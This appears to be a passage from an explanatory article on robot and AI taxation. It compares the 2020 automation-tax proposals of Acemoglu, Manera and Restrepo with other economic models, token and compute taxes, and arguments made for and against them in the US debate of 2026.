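A model by Manera and Michele Fornino, also at MIT, suggests that the price of robots has little effect on employment. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, assume that a robot can do everything a worker does in a given task at a lower running cost. Companies still employ people because demand for their products is unpredictable. They can hire workers when orders rise and dismiss them when orders fall, whereas robots take time and money to install. The remaining jobs are less stable because companies hire people for short periods.

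Fornino and Manera fitted the model to data on robots in 13 US manufacturing industries. A 70 percent fall in the price of robots reduces manufacturing employment by only 0.11 percent, and an equal fall in the cost of installing and adjusting them reduces it by about 1 percent. But if workers become 70 percent less productive relative to robots, employment falls by about 20 percent.

A robot's price matters so little partly because it is a small share of the total cost of installing one. In 2014 a typical welding robot in the car industry cost about $33,000, and the programming, installation, safety barriers and other equipment cost about $100,000 more. A 10 percent tax on the robot alone would raise the cost of the whole system by only about 2.5 percent. An automation tax would need to cover the whole system to have much effect, and even then it would probably save few factory jobs, according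 to the model.

This result does not easily apply to other technology. Fornino and Manera studied only industrial robot arms, when most factories had few of them. Workers' flexibility would protect fewer jobs from software that a company can install quickly. In the model, job losses are also much larger if robots become cheaper, easier to install and more productive at the same time.

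## How do the proposals differ from other robot and AI taxes?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo want less automation because they think too few people have jobs. Other supporters of a robot tax (any tax on robots or automation equipment) want to reduce wage inequality, replace lost tax revenue or protect consumer spending. Each aim calls for a different tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (August 2026), Gordon and Patel complained that people were already debating "which tax?" before anyone had settled what lawmakers were trying to achieve.

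### Why the authors do not propose a uniform robot tax

The 2020 model contains one kind of worker and one representative household, so no tax in it can move income from rich to poor. Manera and his coauthors say only that slower automation may also reduce inequality. They judge an automation tax by whether the extra employment is worth more than the savings companies give up.

A uniform robot tax does worse on this measure. For the task that costs $100 by hand, a 10.15 percent tax on all robots would keep a $95 machine from replacing the worker, as the proposed tax does, but it would also raise the cost of a $50 machine to about $55. The company would still use the $50 machine, so the tax would save no job on that task. It would, however, make the company's products more expensive, so the company would sell less and need fewer people for the rest of the work. The proposed tax doesn't apply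 to the $50 machine, because Acemoglu and colleagues found that more capital in tasks that machines already do raises the demand for labor.

For the same reason, the proposals can combine an automation tax with lower taxes on other capital. The MIT Stone Center cites the authors' calculation for a reform that starts from the tax system of 2000. Congress would have cut the capital tax from 20 to 8.58 percent and added an automation tax of 11.42 percent. Employment would have risen by 2.43 percent, at a cost of about $67,000 per job. That employment gain is more than twice the gain from the actual capital tax cuts, which cost the same revenue.

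Many proposed AI taxes are closer to a uniform tax. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in Chicago Booth Review, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. He reasons, much as in the 2020 paper, that a US company pays Social Security contributions for a worker but not for AI. But a token tax applies equally to software that replaces an accountant and software that helps a nurse practitioner treat more illnesses. Rajan would start with a low rate and might let companies offset the tax with a credit for training workers. A company could use a third of the credit for each year that the worker stays employed, even at another firm.

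### Reducing wage inequality

A robot tax can also help the government redistribute income. Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and a machinist earns $50. The government wants to tax the engineer to support the machinist, but it sees only their incomes, not their skills or hours. If it taxes high incomes too heavily, the engineer may cut back to 20 hours a week, earn as much as a full-time machinist and receive the same support. A robot tax raises the demand for machinists, whom robots replace, and lowers the demand for engineers, who work with robots. If their wages move to $52 and $98, the engineer has to work about 21 hours to match the machinist's income. That makes cutting back slightly less attractive, so the government can redistribute slightly more.

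Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modeled this mechanism with "routine" workers, whom robots can replace, and "non-routine" workers, whom they cannot. The production efficiency theorem does not rule out a robot tax in this model, because the theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker at a different rate, and here it cannot. The tax is worthwhile only while automation is partial. Once robots do all the routine work, there are no routine wages left for the tax to raise, and it only makes production less efficient.

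The best robot tax in this model depends on the rest of the tax system. With a simple income tax, the robot tax can reach 30 percent, but the results are poor for both efficiency and equality. Adding a payment that guarantees everyone a minimum income improves both. With that payment, routine workers eventually stop working and live on government transfers, but they are still better off than under the current tax system. In their August 2020 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues let young people choose their skills. The robot tax is then a temporary measure for today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation.

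Thuemmel (2018), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, added a third group, low-paid manual workers whom robots do not replace. Routine workers earn more than this group and less than professionals. A robot tax raises routine wages relative to both, which narrows the wage gap between routine workers and professionals but widens the one between routine and manual workers. In theory, the best policy could therefore be to subsidize robots.

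Using US data, Thuemmel calculated an optimal tax of 1.8 percent and a gain of $21.14 per person a year if workers cannot change occupation. If they can, some move into the routine jobs that now pay better, which undoes part of the wage change. The optimal rate then falls to 0.86 percent and the gain to $9.22. Thuemmel concluded that gains this small do not make a strong case for the tax.

Thuemmel reports that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found very similar optimal rates by a different method. Their formula needs only a few measurable quantities: how strongly wages respond to robots, how income is divided between workers and robots, and the current marginal income tax rates. They also showed that the optimal tax can fall while robots spread and inequality grows. A large wage gap therefore does not justify a robot tax unless the tax can narrow the gap at a reasonable cost.

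Thuemmel's figures are based on evidence about industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 and may not apply well to AI. If AI mainly replaces well-paid professionals, a tax on it would raise wages at the top, and the same reasoning would support a subsidy instead.

### A model in which the best robot tax is zero

Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, found that the best robot tax is zero under their main assumptions. Their model includes unskilled workers, skilled workers and capitalists, and automation displaces only the unskilled workers. A robot tax funds transfers to unskilled workers but discourages investment, and in the long run the damage cancels the benefit.

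This result depends a lot on how the model treats saving. Capitalists in the model keep investing until they earn a fixed return after tax. A robot tax cannot lower that return in the long run, so capitalists own fewer robots and the economy produces less. In effect, the long-run supply elasticity of capital is infinite, while Acemoglu and colleagues assume 0.65. Nakatani and Miyamoto also leave out labor market frictions, which are the 2020 paper's main reason for taxing labor more lightly.

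The result also depends on how easily robots replace people. The model's elasticity of substitution is 1.9, which means that if robots become 10 percent cheaper relative to unskilled workers, companies raise their ratio of robots to unskilled workers by about 19 percent. Nakatani and Miyamoto acknowledge that a robot tax could be worthwhile if robots and AI replace workers more easily than this.

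Nakatani and Miyamoto's study is a stronger argument against a permanent, uniform robot tax than against the 2020 proposals. They change one tax at a time, so they do not test a higher capital tax combined with a lower labor tax. They also compare only long-run outcomes, which leaves out the workers whom Guerreiro and colleagues want to protect during the transition. Their finding that a lower tax on unskilled wages raises total welfare supports the labor tax cut in the 2020 proposals, although such a cut can hurt displaced workers by reducing their transfers. Their findings on consumption taxes look less stable, because the July 2026 version of the paper favors an increase and another version favored a cut.

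Kleven and Zidar's *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (2026) develops another task-based theory, similar to the 2020 model.

### Replacing lost tax revenue

Bill Gates wants companies that replace workers with robots to make up for the taxes the workers paid. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that their argument is different, because in their model the best robot tax under full automation is zero, even though the government collects no tax from routine workers.

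Labor taxes provide two-thirds of federal revenue according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief for the research organization RAND, and about three-quarters according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Wenger called job displacement by AI a real risk to the budget.

Automation could reduce tax revenue. At the tax rates in the 2020 paper, a worker who costs a company $100 generates about $25 in tax. A machine that does the same work for $95 generates only about $1, because most of the $95 covers wear and tear and the rest is taxed at an effective rate of 5 percent. The actual loss would be smaller, since the people who build the machine also pay tax and the displaced worker may find another job.

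ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to find new work, as they did in earlier waves of technological change, and therefore advises Congress not to redesign the tax system around a shrinking labor share. In ITIF's model, if the government taxed only wages and AI raised national income by 10 percent, the labor share could fall from 56 to about 51 percent before revenue declined. Even if revenue held steady, the budget could worsen if spending on displaced workers rose.

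The automation tax in the 2020 paper would be a poor way to replace lost revenue, since it raises no money directly. A tax meant for that purpose has to collect money from companies that keep automating. The paper's main proposal is more useful because it moves part of the tax burden from labor to capital, making the budget less dependent on wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would be more cautious about taxing capital. For today's economy, they recommend raising revenue mainly from taxes on labor income and broad consumption taxes. As AI advances, they expect labor taxes to lose importance first. Consumption taxes could also lose importance if autonomous AI systems eventually produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources, since people would then consume a smaller share of output. In their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI services that people buy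 for their own use from AI that companies use in production. The 2020 proposals apply to capital used in production, including software.

### Protecting consumer spending

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that companies automate too much because laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automation saves $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and a laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income through a new job or benefits. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by $35. If ten equal companies share the market, the company that automates loses only $3.50, and its competitors lose the other $31.50.

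Each further task is harder to automate, so companies eventually stop, but with these numbers they automate almost twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits. They cannot solve the problem by agreement, because each company gains by automating more whatever the others do. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would make each company account for the whole $35 loss. A monopolist already bears the full loss, so it would need no tax.

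This argument applies to much more than so-so automation. The AI in the example cuts the cost of a task by 70 percent, and companies still use too much of it. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each company hopes to take customers from its competitors, and those gains cancel out when all of them automate. Unlike the automation tax of Acemoglu and colleagues, this tax would be useful even if ordinary taxes on capital and labor were optimal.

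Falk and Tsoukalas's argument is weakest in its assumption that nothing replaces the lost spending. In their basic model, company owners spend nothing on the industry's products. They relax this assumption in an extension and find that the problem remains, but the model covers only one industry. Across the whole economy, lower interest rates or more public spending could replace much of the lost demand without a tax on automation. In March 2026 they concluded that only an automation tax could correct the problem, but they dropped that claim from the abstract of their November revision.

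### The US debate in 2026

Congress has so far moved in the opposite direction from the 2020 proposals. The table separates laws from plans and ideas.

| Status | Measure | Relation to the 2020 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Permanent 100 percent bonus depreciation | Lowers the tax on equipment and software, which the authors want to raise |
| State and local law | Sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions for data centers | Make the computing power behind AI cheaper |
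| Senators' plans | Ron Wyden: fewer tax benefits for new data centers, and a new excise tax to help affected communities and workers | Would reduce some tax advantages of capital, but only for data centers |
| Senators' plans | Bernie Sanders: a one-time tax that gives the public half of the shares of leading AI companies | Would share AI profits without making automation more expensive for the companies that use it |
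| Ideas | Equal taxes on labor and capital | Closest to the authors' main proposal |
| Ideas | Taxes on robots, layoffs, tokens or computing power | Mostly broader than the authors' automation tax |

Sanders's plan comes from a June 2026 New York Times column quoted by TaxProf Blog. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Brookings reviewed the options in *Taxing artificial intelligence* (October 2026).

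Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes equal taxation of labor and capital among the 34 options but does not recommend any single one. He cites the 2020 paper as evidence that the law taxes capital more lightly. The authors' proposal goes further than equal taxation by taxing capital more heavily than labor. The billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban have also offered ideas that go beyond equal taxation, including taxing labor less than capital. The Tax Foundation noted their ideas skeptically.

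Higher corporate tax rates would miss some of the best-known AI companies for now. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owe no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Five profitable technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, received about $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The 2020 proposals instead target companies throughout the economy that decide whether to buy AI or hire people.

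The MIT Stone Center argues that before Congress designs a new tax on AI, it should notice that the existing tax code already encourages companies to replace workers. The center does not expect tax reform alone to redirect AI research, because it thinks this research also reflects industry leaders' vision of machines that can replace people in many tasks.

A fixed automation tax could be a mistake if AI raises the demand for workers. Choi and Connell (summarized in TaxProf Blog, 2026) therefore propose equalizing the tax treatment of capital and labor, and also taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when they rise. Of the policies they compared in their model, only this one improves welfare whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them. But real wages also fall because of recessions and inflation, so the government could end up taxing automation for wage declines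 it did not cause.

### The case against taxing AI

Some critics deny that the tax code favors machines. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel points out that companies have always deducted wages in full in the year they pay them. Full expensing gives machines the same treatment, so Michel does not consider it a subsidy. He argues that the capital tax rate in the 2020 paper is low largely because the calculation does not account for the timing of deductions.

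Michel is right about the company's deductions. At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, $100 of wages and a $100 machine each save the company $21. But the government also collects payroll and income taxes on the wages, and it collects much less from the investors who earn the return on the machine. Supporters of expensing can answer that investors often bought their shares with after-tax earnings. Equal deductions therefore don't resolve the dispute, which is partly about whether the government should also tax the return on savings.

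Another objection is that a tax on machines hurts the workers it is meant to help. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* rejects the assumption that gains for capital must be losses for labor. The factory studies of bonus depreciation support this view, since employment grew along with investment. In the task-based model, however, the effect on workers depends on what the machine does.

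Michel also warns that very high taxes on AI would move its development abroad. Taxes on AI developers carry more of this risk than taxes on companies that use AI in the United States. Rajan's token tax would also cover foreign providers, though Rajan concedes that payments to them are harder to track.

Other skeptics think the government can manage with the taxes it has. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says he does not expect AI to displace workers too quickly for the country to cope. Income and consumption taxes would still work, and they don't require a definition of a robot or a token. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, prefers changes that would make sense however AI develops, such as a shift toward consumption taxes, better unemployment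 insurance and better tax treatment of worker training.

According to a review on TaxProf Blog, the legal scholar Assaf Harpaz agrees that the tax code favors capital over labor but objects that robot taxes treat AI as a harm like pollution. His objection applies to a uniform robot tax and, less strongly, to Manera's proposed automation tax, but not to Manera's main proposal, which includes no separate tax on automation.
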